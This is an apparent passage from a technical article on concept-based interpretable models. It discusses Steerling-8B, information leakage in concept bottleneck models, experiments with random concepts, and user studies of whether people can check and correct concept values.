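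The automatic labels are less reliable than the names. On new passages, a language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Human ratings on matched samples from earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's.

A label also covers a whole passage without showing which words express the concept. During training, the probability that a passage contains concept i is

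1 − (1 − k_i at token 1) · (1 − k_i at token 2) · …

This is a probabilistic OR over the tokens. The model can satisfy a label with one clear activation, but also with many faint ones. In a passage of 150 tokens, a value of 0.01 at every token gives a probability of 0.78. Guide Labs reports an area under the curve of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in text, but that doesn't establish that the concepts are active at the right words. Later in training, Guide Labs added about 400 million tokens that were labeled individually.

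The discovered concepts have no labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues against decomposing ordinary models after training, because there are infinitely many ways to divide up activations and nothing marks one as correct. The same difficulty seems to apply to the company's own discovered concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Unlike the features of an autoencoder attached later, they take part in the model's calculation, but a person still has to work out what each one means.

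### The performance claims

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025, on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation for training. Steerling-8B's average of 51.6 is about 11% below theirs, and higher than that of two older models. One test accounts for that lead. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

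| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K before a final stage of training with more mathematics and code raised its score to 44.4. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek therefore probably reflects its training data more than its design.

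These comparisons don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in many other ways. Guide Labs therefore trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept layer. The performance gap was small and stayed roughly constant as the models grew, which Ismail and colleagues call a "fixed tax". The largest model in the newer set of experiments used about 250 times less computation than Steerling-8B. Results from the smallest models are hard to interpret, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the lowest size but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The experiments make it unlikely that the gap grows steeply with model size, but measuring it directly for Steerling-8B would require an otherwise identical model without concepts.

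### Do the named concepts drive the output?

In *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions. Simulus compared this to "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Such training can improve the signal without changing the behaviour behind it.

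*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* comes closest to answering the objection. Taken literally, the objection fails, because each named concept is a term in the score and changing its value changes the score. But a concept's value can affect the score for reasons that its name doesn't cover. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, so its name would be misleading even though its contribution would be numerically correct.

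Guide Labs tried to prevent this during training by replacing the model's own concept values with the labels, which contain no hidden information. It did so at every step in the beginning and about half the time by the end of the main training. In the final stage it reduced the share to zero, because no labels are available when people use the model, so the last part of training had no such safeguard. The match between concept names and favoured tokens did not get worse (3.73 before and 3.77 after), but that measure would not detect gender hidden in "sports".

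Tests of steering give more direct evidence. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations in earlier layers, then checks whether the text turns to that concept. After the main training, this often failed for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to activate a concept whenever its vector was added and to produce words typical of that concept. A combined score for relevance and fluency, with a maximum of 2, rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

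The training aimed at exactly this response, so the improvement shows that people can now steer the model towards a concept. It is weaker evidence that the concept drives the text without that steering.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) independently tested Steerling-8B on medical questions by replacing its concept values with chosen ones. It also tested other techniques on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concluded overall that such methods fail to correct a language model's errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The paper describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only 8% of them under medicine, so the concepts may have been too coarse for the task. Even so, a clinician could not assume that correcting a concept's value in Steerling-8B would correct the answer, although it often does in a model for x-rays.

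### What a reader can read in each design

| Design | Concept name | Association | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association table | The user chooses it | Readable entry by entry | Readable, one per concept for a yes-or-no outcome |
| Post-hoc model | A person chooses it | Unreadable vector, with labelled examples to inspect | Readable |
| Label-free model | A language model writes it | Unreadable vector that imitates CLIP | Readable if the model keeps few |
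| EZPC | A language model writes it | Unreadable vector that starts as CLIP's vector for the phrase | Readable, but 4,751 per class on ImageNet |
| UCBM | None at first, only matching pieces of images | Unreadable vector | Readable, with 42 concepts active per ImageNet picture |
| M-CBM | GPT-4.1 writes it after finding the pattern | Unreadable vector, with up to 1,000 marked images to inspect | Readable, about five per class score |
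| Steerling-8B, named concepts | A language model writes it before training | Unreadable network, with labelled passages to inspect | Readable for one token at a time |
| Steerling-8B, discovered concepts | None at first | Unreadable network, without labels | Readable for one token at a time |

The middle column also determines which mistakes a user can repair. In an association table, deleting a wrong entry corrects the concept for every patient. The other designs have no such entry, but the user can change the concept's value for one case, remove the concept altogether, or collect better examples and retrain the concept layer. After retraining, the user can't tell from reading the new vector whether the mistake is gone.

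## When a named concept carries information its name does not state

A concept can have a fitting name and a correct value and still mislead. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that.

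Suppose a treatment is right only for high-grade tumours that have spread, and the biopsy contains some faint sign of the spread. Training could then produce the concept values below, with a weight of 200 on "high-grade" and a bias of −144 (all the numbers are invented):

| Tumour | Value of "high-grade" | Score | Probability of recommending treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | 0.10 | −124 | 0.00 |
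| High-grade, has not spread | 0.71 | −2 | 0.12 |
| High-grade, has spread | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |

A reader would take both 0.71 and 0.73 to mean "probably high-grade". The difference between them has nothing to do with grade, but it decides the treatment. This is leakage, and it doesn't show up in concept accuracy because all three grades are correct with a cut-off of 0.5.

Interventions also go wrong. If a pathologist confirms that the second tumour is high-grade and sets its value to 1, the score jumps from −2 to 56, and the model recommends the treatment for a cancer that has not spread.

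Leakage is common because training often rewards it. When both layers learn together, the computer minimises

λ · concept error + task error

Moving a concept's value from 0.71 to 0.73 hardly changes the concept error, but it can greatly reduce the task error. Parisini and colleagues show this on artificial data with two concepts, where the outcome is "yes" if either concept is present. With λ at 0.01, the values of one concept followed the outcome more closely than they followed the concept itself.

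### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They write I(c; y) for the mutual information between a concept c and the outcome y, and H(y) for the total uncertainty about y, or its entropy. The *concepts-task leakage* of a concept is

CTL = max(0, I(computed value; y) / H(y) − I(true value; y) / H(y))

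In the cancer example, suppose that half the tumours are high-grade and half the tumours of each grade have spread. A quarter of patients then need the treatment, and H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true grade removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, or 38%. Knowing the computed value removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

Concepts can also leak information about each other. The value for "wing colour" might help to reveal the beak shape, for instance, by more than wing colours and beak shapes really go together. *Interconcept leakage* measures this for concepts i and j, with ĉ for computed values and c for true ones:

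ICL = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

Both measures need true concept labels for at least a sample of cases, so they can't be used on many models that get their labels from a program.

A simpler test is to replace the computed concept values with the true ones and see whether predictions improve. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept value and every final answer right. When given the true values, one model did as well as a prediction layer trained on true values from the start, while the other scored 67 percentage points lower. Such a drop proves leakage, but a good result doesn't rule it out. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the size of the drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, which uses extra networks trained to predict each concept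 from the others' values, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure also indicated leakage in models that pass on only zeros and ones, where Parisini and colleagues take leakage to be zero.

They trace leakage to several design choices, including a low λ and concept values that can express more than the labels do. Leakage also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed.

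The last cause particularly affects readable models. When the outcome was not a weighted sum of the concepts but the prediction layer could only compute one, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. In the earlier example, hospital care raises the risk except for women giving birth. An opaque concept layer can get around the limits of the weighted sum by giving "hospital care" a lower value for those women. The weights then look simple because the concept layer handles the exception.

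### How two linear layers become one

In post-hoc and label-free models, each concept value is a weighted sum of activations, apart from some rescaling. If z is the list of activations, W_c the table of concept vectors and W_f the weights of the prediction layer, then

concepts = W_c z

scores = W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

Each layer is a table of numbers, and multiplying them gives another table, so the two layers are a single linear model of the activations. A user still sees named concepts with weights, but the model could make the same predictions without the concepts.

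If there are as many independent concept vectors as activations, the named concepts do not restrict the model. W_c then has an inverse, so training can produce any linear model W by choosing W_f = W W_c⁻¹. If there are fewer, each row of W must be a linear combination of the concept vectors, which excludes some models. Limiting the number of non-zero weights excludes more.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem and demonstrate it with two sets of irrelevant concepts. One set consisted of 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan". The other came from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and included "jurisprudentes" and "fifth". On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, linear concept models were more than 85% accurate with either set, compared with 91.3% for a linear model that used the activations directly.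 A concept bottleneck model can therefore classify photographs accurately using concepts that have nothing to do with them, so its accuracy is no evidence for its explanation.

### Why random concepts keep the information

The result may seem surprising, since a random concept vector mixes all the activations together. But several different mixtures can be enough to work out what went into them. Take three activations where the third always equals the sum of the other two, and two meaningless concepts:

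c_1 = 2z_1 − z_2 + z_3

c_2 = z_1 + 3z_2 − z_3

Substituting z_3 = z_1 + z_2 gives c_1 = 3z_1 and c_2 = 2z_2. If the concept values are 3 and 4, the activations must be 1, 2 and 3. Two numbers are enough to recover three activations because the activations vary in only two independent ways.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove the general version. If the activations vary in m independent ways, m random concept vectors almost certainly preserve everything. In symbols, let z = Us, where s holds the m underlying numbers, and let P contain the random vectors. Then

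c = Pz = (PU)s, so s = (PU)⁺c and z = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves such equations when there are at least as many concepts as unknowns.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for smooth surfaces covers that case approximately. The number of random vectors it requires grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with the number of activations. A network with thousands of activations may therefore need far fewer random concepts than activations to preserve most of its information.

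Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, two general image collections and an artificial dataset. As they added random concepts, task accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer, and they could reconstruct the activations more exactly. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

### Concepts that are simply wrong

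A concept can also fail to measure what it is named for, and Schmalwasser and colleagues call such a concept unfaithful. This fault can occur separately from measuring something extra. In one of their models, every concept value was correct, but the prediction layer still used leaked information.

They studied unfaithful concepts on pictures of single objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, where the true concepts are known. The task has 36 classes, so guessing is right 2.8% of the time. They compared a prediction layer trained on the computed concept values with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right:

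| Training of the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained layer | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
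| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer predicts the class almost perfectly in every row, so its accuracy doesn't reveal any of the failures. This is because the class can still be recovered from the concept values even when they don't match their names.

One source of failure is a difference between the pictures used to teach the concept and those in the task. The concept layer that learned "striped" and other concepts from abstract patterns was right 98% of the time on such patterns but only 77% of the time on the objects. To estimate the risk in advance, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If its error rate is e, the distance between the sets is roughly

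d = 2(1 − 2e)

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. In theory, the concept error on the task is at most the error on the teaching pictures plus d/2 and some smaller terms. That limit says nothing when d is 2, because it then allows an error of 100%. But d works well for comparing sets of teaching pictures. Its correlation with the real loss of accuracy was above 0.9 on the artificial objects and above 0.85 on the birds, and calculating it requires no concept labels for the task.

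The other source is labels that are wrong in a consistent way. When training ends, the remaining pull towards the true concept is proportional to the average of

(label given − true label) × activation

Random labeling mistakes are equally likely at high and low activations, so they cancel out. That is why a model trained with 25% label noise still got 98% of concept values right. But mistakes that follow a pattern do not cancel out, so if a program labels every picture of water "boat", the concept vector for "boat" will respond to water.

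All three labelling programs made mistakes of this kind. The average correlation between their errors and the activations was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using this correlation to choose between programs. That would favour Grounding DINO, although its concepts did far worse than the others under the fixed rule. Its concept accuracy of 85% also overstates its performance, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture. If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, answering "no" every time would be right at least 70% of the time, and Grounding DINO's main fault was often missing concepts that were present.

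The angle between learned and true concept vectors, another of their measures, does not help compare these programs. It was about as poor for the model with random label noise, whose concepts were nearly all correct, as for the models that learned from the programs' labels.

### Does a non-linear concept layer solve the problem?

Tapli and colleagues propose to prevent the collapse by making the concept layer non-linear. Their version has two steps, with a function between them that sets negative numbers to zero:

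concepts = W_2 · max(0, W_1 z)

With this change, accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts, whereas the linear model was equally accurate with both. The change is an improvement because the concept list now affects accuracy.

But the claim that the model can no longer bypass its concepts goes too far. The prediction layer is still linear, so

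scores = W_f W_2 · max(0, W_1 z)

and W_f and W_2 merge into one table just as before. The model has become a linear model of the intermediate numbers max(0, W_1 z) instead of the activations. Nor do those numbers have to lose anything. For any number u, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, so a layer with enough units can store each activation as such a pair, and the next step can restore it. Training doesn't seem to find this solution, because it fits the concept layer only to an image-text model's similarities between pictures and concept names. Even so, the model with relevant concepts reached 85.5%, so random strings must have reached about 60%, where guessing would give 1%.

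Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof covers a different kind of non-linearity, which is applied to the finished concept values and gives every input a different output. An example is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A prediction layer can undo this function and recover the activations exactly, but the proof doesn't apply to a plain weighted sum, the most readable kind of prediction layer, because it can't undo the function. In practice the difference may be small, because tanh barely changes small numbers (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so a concept layer that keeps its values small is almost linear.

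The comparison with random strings therefore works better as a test than the non-linear layer does as a fix. If a model does nearly as well with random strings, its concepts explain little. A large gap shows that the list of concepts matters, but it doesn't show that each value contains only the information its name describes. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models still need checking for leakage.

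They also offer a way to check the concept list before any training, by measuring how evenly similarity is spread among the 100 concepts most similar to each image. For ImageNet100, the spread was equivalent to about 39 equally active concepts with a relevant list, 90 with a Roman law list and 96 with random strings. For bird photographs, the difference was much smaller, with 74 for the human-written attributes and 89 for Roman law, even though the attributes certainly describe birds.

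### Leakage in association tables

Association tables also collapse into a single linear model if the threshold is removed. Each concept value is then simply a total of counts, and the score is

score = sum over concepts j of w_j · (sum over features i of A_ij·x_i) + b

Adding up by feature instead of by concept gives

score = sum over features i of (sum over concepts j of A_ij·w_j) · x_i + b

The expression in brackets is the weight of feature i, which is the sum of the weights of the concepts it belongs to. With the invented weights from the psychiatric example, every lorazepam prescription would add 0.6, and a code listed under both anxiety and hospital care would add 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The example patient has four anxiety items and one emergency visit, so the score would be 2.4 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 2.6 instead of 0.8.

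This collapse does much less harm than the one in Tapli and colleagues' experiment. A free linear model of the psychiatric records has 989 weights. Here, four concept weights determine all 989. Every unlisted code has a weight of zero, and every listed code's weight is one of at most 15 possible sums of the concept weights, so training can't reproduce an arbitrary linear model. This protection comes from having few lists and a person who approves them. Restricting the table to zeros and ones isn't enough, because with 989 different random lists the table would generally have an inverse, and any linear model would be possible again.

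The threshold restricts the model further, because each concept outputs only a yes or no. Four concepts therefore carry at most four bits, while a single concept score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. An association table cannot represent score differences such as 0.71 versus 0.73.

The bits that do pass can still mean something other than the concept's name. Lage and Doshi-Velez's program searches for features that improve the predictions, including proxies, and these stay out only if the user rejects them. A feature is hard to reject when it does indicate the concept but covers only some of the people the concept applies to.

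Suppose 1,000 patients have anxiety, and 200 of them attended a specialist anxiety clinic because their illness was severe. Of those 200, 60% later receive an antipsychotic, compared with 40% of the other 800. The user is right to approve the clinic's code for the concept "anxiety", because it is good evidence of anxiety. But if the list contains only that code, 60% of the patients with the concept receive an antipsychotic, whereas a complete list would give 44%. The concept then largely means "severe anxiety", although its name is still "anxiety".

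This can count as leakage under Parisini and colleagues' definition if the short list carries more information about the outcome than the true concept does. The extra information comes from which patients the list misses. The "mention of service" list that contained only "reservation" is probably another example. Refusing bad entries can't prevent this, so the user also has to check which common signs of the concept are missing.

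### Limiting what a concept can carry

For models with opaque concept layers, the simplest remedy is to imitate the association table. The designer trains the concept layer on concept labels alone, rounds its values to zero or one, and trains the prediction layer on the true labels. This removes most of the opportunity for leakage. However, Schmalwasser and colleagues' results suggest that such a model will perform badly if its concepts are wrong, because its prediction layer can't adapt to them.

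Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires a concept's value to contain the concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. They add a penalty for the rest. For a yes-or-no concept, it amounts to

γ · (value − target)²

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls all high-grade tumours towards the same value, whether or not they have spread. Training also adds random noise to each value, which drowns out small differences.

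To test the method, they left some relevant properties out of the concept list and measured how much the concept values revealed about them. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about those properties the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts would remove. The robot arm pictures show an arm holding an object, and the task is to name the object's shape.

| Penalty | Robot arm: leaked | Robot arm: task accuracy | CIFAR-10 photographs: leaked | CIFAR-10 photographs: task accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: task accuracy |
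|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the robot arm pictures, the strongest penalty removes all the leakage but also three quarters of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss should not count against the method, because the listed concepts never contained enough information to name the shape. The original 99.9% accuracy came from other information. Their point about what the accuracy meant is fair, but nobody would use the resulting model. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty lowers accuracy by about three points and leaves nearly all the leaked information in place.

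Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report a remedy that usually raises accuracy. They limit how much the concepts C reveal about the input X, while rewarding what the concepts reveal about the outcome Y and their agreement with the internal representation Z:

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C)

On bird photographs, adding this penalty raised a standard model from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, another collection of labelled photographs, the best version rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an opaque network. On pictures of animals, the effects were small, some positive and some negative.

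Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and better results from interventions, but the formula doesn't guarantee either. Adding one bit of information about the outcome to a concept raises both I(C; Y) and I(X; C) by 1, whatever the concept is named. If β is below 1, including that bit improves the objective. The penalty discourages irrelevant detail more than it discourages useful information under the wrong name, which may be why it doesn't reduce accuracy the way Almudévar and colleagues' penalty does.

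### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The argument starts from *incomplete* concept lists, which lack something the task needs. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales". Most real lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and people can't foresee every concept they will need. A model that uses only the concepts on an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that anyone will use it.

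The proposed alternative is "benign leakage", in which the representation contains the missing information but keeps it separate from the part that an intervention changes. To encourage this, the designer adds a term to the training objective that measures the task error when all the concepts have their true values. The model must then make good use of both correct concepts and the additional information.

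Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the 200 bird species with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model without leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, with 500 unnamed activations beside the 22 concepts, was right 73.3% of the time. Its concept values were almost as good, and correcting them improved its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as when the model without leakage was trained twice from different random starting points. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same.

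These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, and doesn't dispute that leaked information may include accidental patterns that fail in new settings. The paper's main challenge to critics is to explain what a leaky model lacks if it has accurate concepts, responds to corrections and gives its largest weights to the same concepts.

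The named concepts alone don't account for the prediction. Comparing the largest weights ignores how many small ones there are. If five named concepts each contribute 2 to a score and 500 unnamed activations each contribute 0.1, the named part adds 10 and the unnamed part adds 50. In the bird model, the unnamed part raises accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%, so it must determine the predicted species for many birds. Someone who reads only the concepts can't tell which birds those are.

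Leakage can improve a model's response to interventions, so good intervention results don't rule it out either. Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent". An intervention selects the list that matches the truth. Because training includes interventions, these models can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever list is correct for that case. Parisini and colleagues found this on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. The hybrid model doesn't have this particular flaw, because an intervention there only inserts a plain true value.

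The hybrid model's success supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Its extra information sits in separate activations, so the values under the 22 names can stay close to what those names mean. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage, but it is much less misleading than hiding the spread of a cancer in the value for tumour grade. When the prediction layer is a weighted sum, the program can show the unnamed part as a separate term for each case, as Steerling-8B does with its residual, and flag every prediction that would change without it. A large unnamed term may be acceptable in a bird guide, but a clinician could treat it as a sign that the model relies on something nobody has checked.

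People can also detect an incomplete list and often repair it. Parisini and colleagues recommend first fitting several prediction layers to the true concept labels, from a weighted sum up to complex networks. If only the complex ones do well, the weighted sum is the problem. If none do, the list is incomplete, and the designer should look for more concepts or conclude that the available data don't suit a concept-based model. With an association table, adding a missing concept takes one more seed and a few more questions, and adds one more list for people to read.

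## Whether people can check the two layers

Checking a two-layer model involves several different tasks. In the psychiatric example, a clinician might:

- go through the list for "anxiety" and decide whether each code belongs there
- simulate the model, for example by working out the example patient's probability of 0.69 from the weights
- notice that the model's prediction is wrong for this patient
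- correct a concept's value, for example because the emergency visit belongs to someone else

A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Anyone with a calculator can compute 0.69 without any idea whether the patient will receive an antipsychotic. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, whose explanations may help people predict an answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

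### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied how people spot a model's wrong predictions and fix its concept values. Of their 705 participants, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items and got no feedback. For each task, the model used six concepts, three pointing to each answer, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails and "striped chest" and "white throat" for birds. The researchers removed sender addresses from the emails so people couldn't rely on a clue the model lacked.

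Participants received one of four levels of support. In the three groups with a model, its answer was right for eight of the ten items and wrong for two. The table shows how often people's own final answers were right:

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

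With the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With the birds, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the answer alone was not. This doesn't show that concepts are better than the answer alone, because the difference between them was not significant. Being able to change the concepts made almost no difference to the averages.

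Seeing the model's concepts helped people resist its wrong answers about emails. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). For birds, the clear gains came when the model was right. People without support identified 74% of those birds correctly, compared with 85% for people who saw the model's answer and about 90% for people who also saw its concepts.

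### Who corrects a concept

People who could change concepts were more likely to change those the model had got wrong than those it had got right. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones for the emails, and 33% and 5% for the birds. Some of the unnecessary changes to email concepts may have been reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on only 74% of the labels for the emails, compared with 90% for the birds.

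But most wrong concepts stayed wrong, partly because about a third of these participants never changed any (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the birds). If they saw as many errors as the others did, the others changed about a third of the wrong email concepts and about half of the wrong bird concepts.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts can improve on an opaque assistant if people use them. When they leave out the people who never changed a concept, accuracy on the birds rises to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But this is no longer a comparison between random groups. People who change concepts may also look harder at the bird, and the group that saw only the answer still includes its less careful members.

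The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out the non-users did not improve the email results comparably. Their tables weaken this argument. In the email study, leaving out the non-users raised the advantage of interactive concepts over the answer alone from 0.9 to 2.0 standard errors. In the bird study, the p-values imply a rise from about 1.6 to 2.6. The shift was about the same in both studies, but only the bird result crossed the significance threshold. A fairer test would require everyone in the interactive group to confirm or change each concept before answering, and include all of them in the comparison.

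People were also right more often on birds for which they had changed a concept (88%) than on other birds (79%). For emails, the two rates were about the same (82% and 83%). People chose when to make changes, so this comparison has a similar weakness.

In the bird study, the researchers excluded an unusually high share of participants (38%), mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the group without support and only 9 were in the group with interactive concepts. The people who remained in the unsupported group may therefore have been more attentive than those who remained in the other groups, in which case the study would understate the benefit of support.

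Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. But once the researchers left out the non-users, people with interactive concepts agreed less that the system outperforms a human novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 for the emails and 4 for the birds, compared with 4 and 5 for people who saw only the answer. This was one of eight questions, and the result comes from the same self-selected people. Lower trust is also not obviously bad when the model is wrong one time in five.

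A wrong concept can also make people doubt a correct answer. In a further analysis of birds that the model had classified correctly, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed to reject its answer more often as the number of wrong concepts rose, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own.

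### When correcting a concept doesn't help

In Koh and colleagues' simulation, replacing concept values with the true ones made the predictions much more accurate. Real users have had less success. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten photographs of skin conditions. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", to predict whether a condition was malignant. Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to concept values. These changes tended to maintain or improve the concepts' accuracy, but mostly did not improve the model's predictions.

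Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer. One reason may be that clinicians used a slider that allowed values between "absent" and "present", and about half the changes looked more like exploration than correction. Another may be that the prediction layer was a small neural network, so the clinicians could not see which concepts mattered. With a weighted sum, they could have looked at the weights first and corrected only the concepts that could change the result.

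In the same paper, 104 people without professional experience played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the value of the player's hand, improved people's choice of moves. With an accurate model, the share of good moves was 84.6% without concepts and 91.0% with them. Of the 52 people who could change the concepts, 23 did, but changing them brought no further significant improvement. The groups had only 13 people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

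### A visible formula can hide a large error

The best-known experiments on readable weighted sums are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. Its predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

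People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, while those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Adding up yes-or-no concepts should be easier than multiplying square feet by dollars, but the result suggests that visible weights alone don't make a model easy to work out. People who saw the simple formula also didn't follow the model more closely, although most would have made better estimates if they had.

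The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds the full $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raise the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, although one would expect them to notice the problem more easily. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

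Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula overload people and distract them from the apartment's odd layout. Two later experiments fit this explanation. In one, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the other, half of the participants saw a message in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The formula made no significant difference for them, but it again made the error harder to correct for the other half.

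The warning would help people whatever their reason for missing the problem, so it doesn't settle what that reason was. "Overload" also seems a strong word for a formula with two weights, which was the only version in that last experiment. Perhaps people find a visible formula persuasive, and someone who has just read that a bathroom is worth $350,000 accepts the same price for the third one. Under either explanation, people should judge a case before they see the model's prediction, and the program should flag unusual cases. The researchers also suggest hiding the weights until the user asks for them.

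A later experiment supports part of these findings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The model added up six curves, for features such as temperature and time of day, and half of the participants saw the curves. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of the people who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60% of the others. The average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to reliably detect such a small effect on the error. But letting people adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

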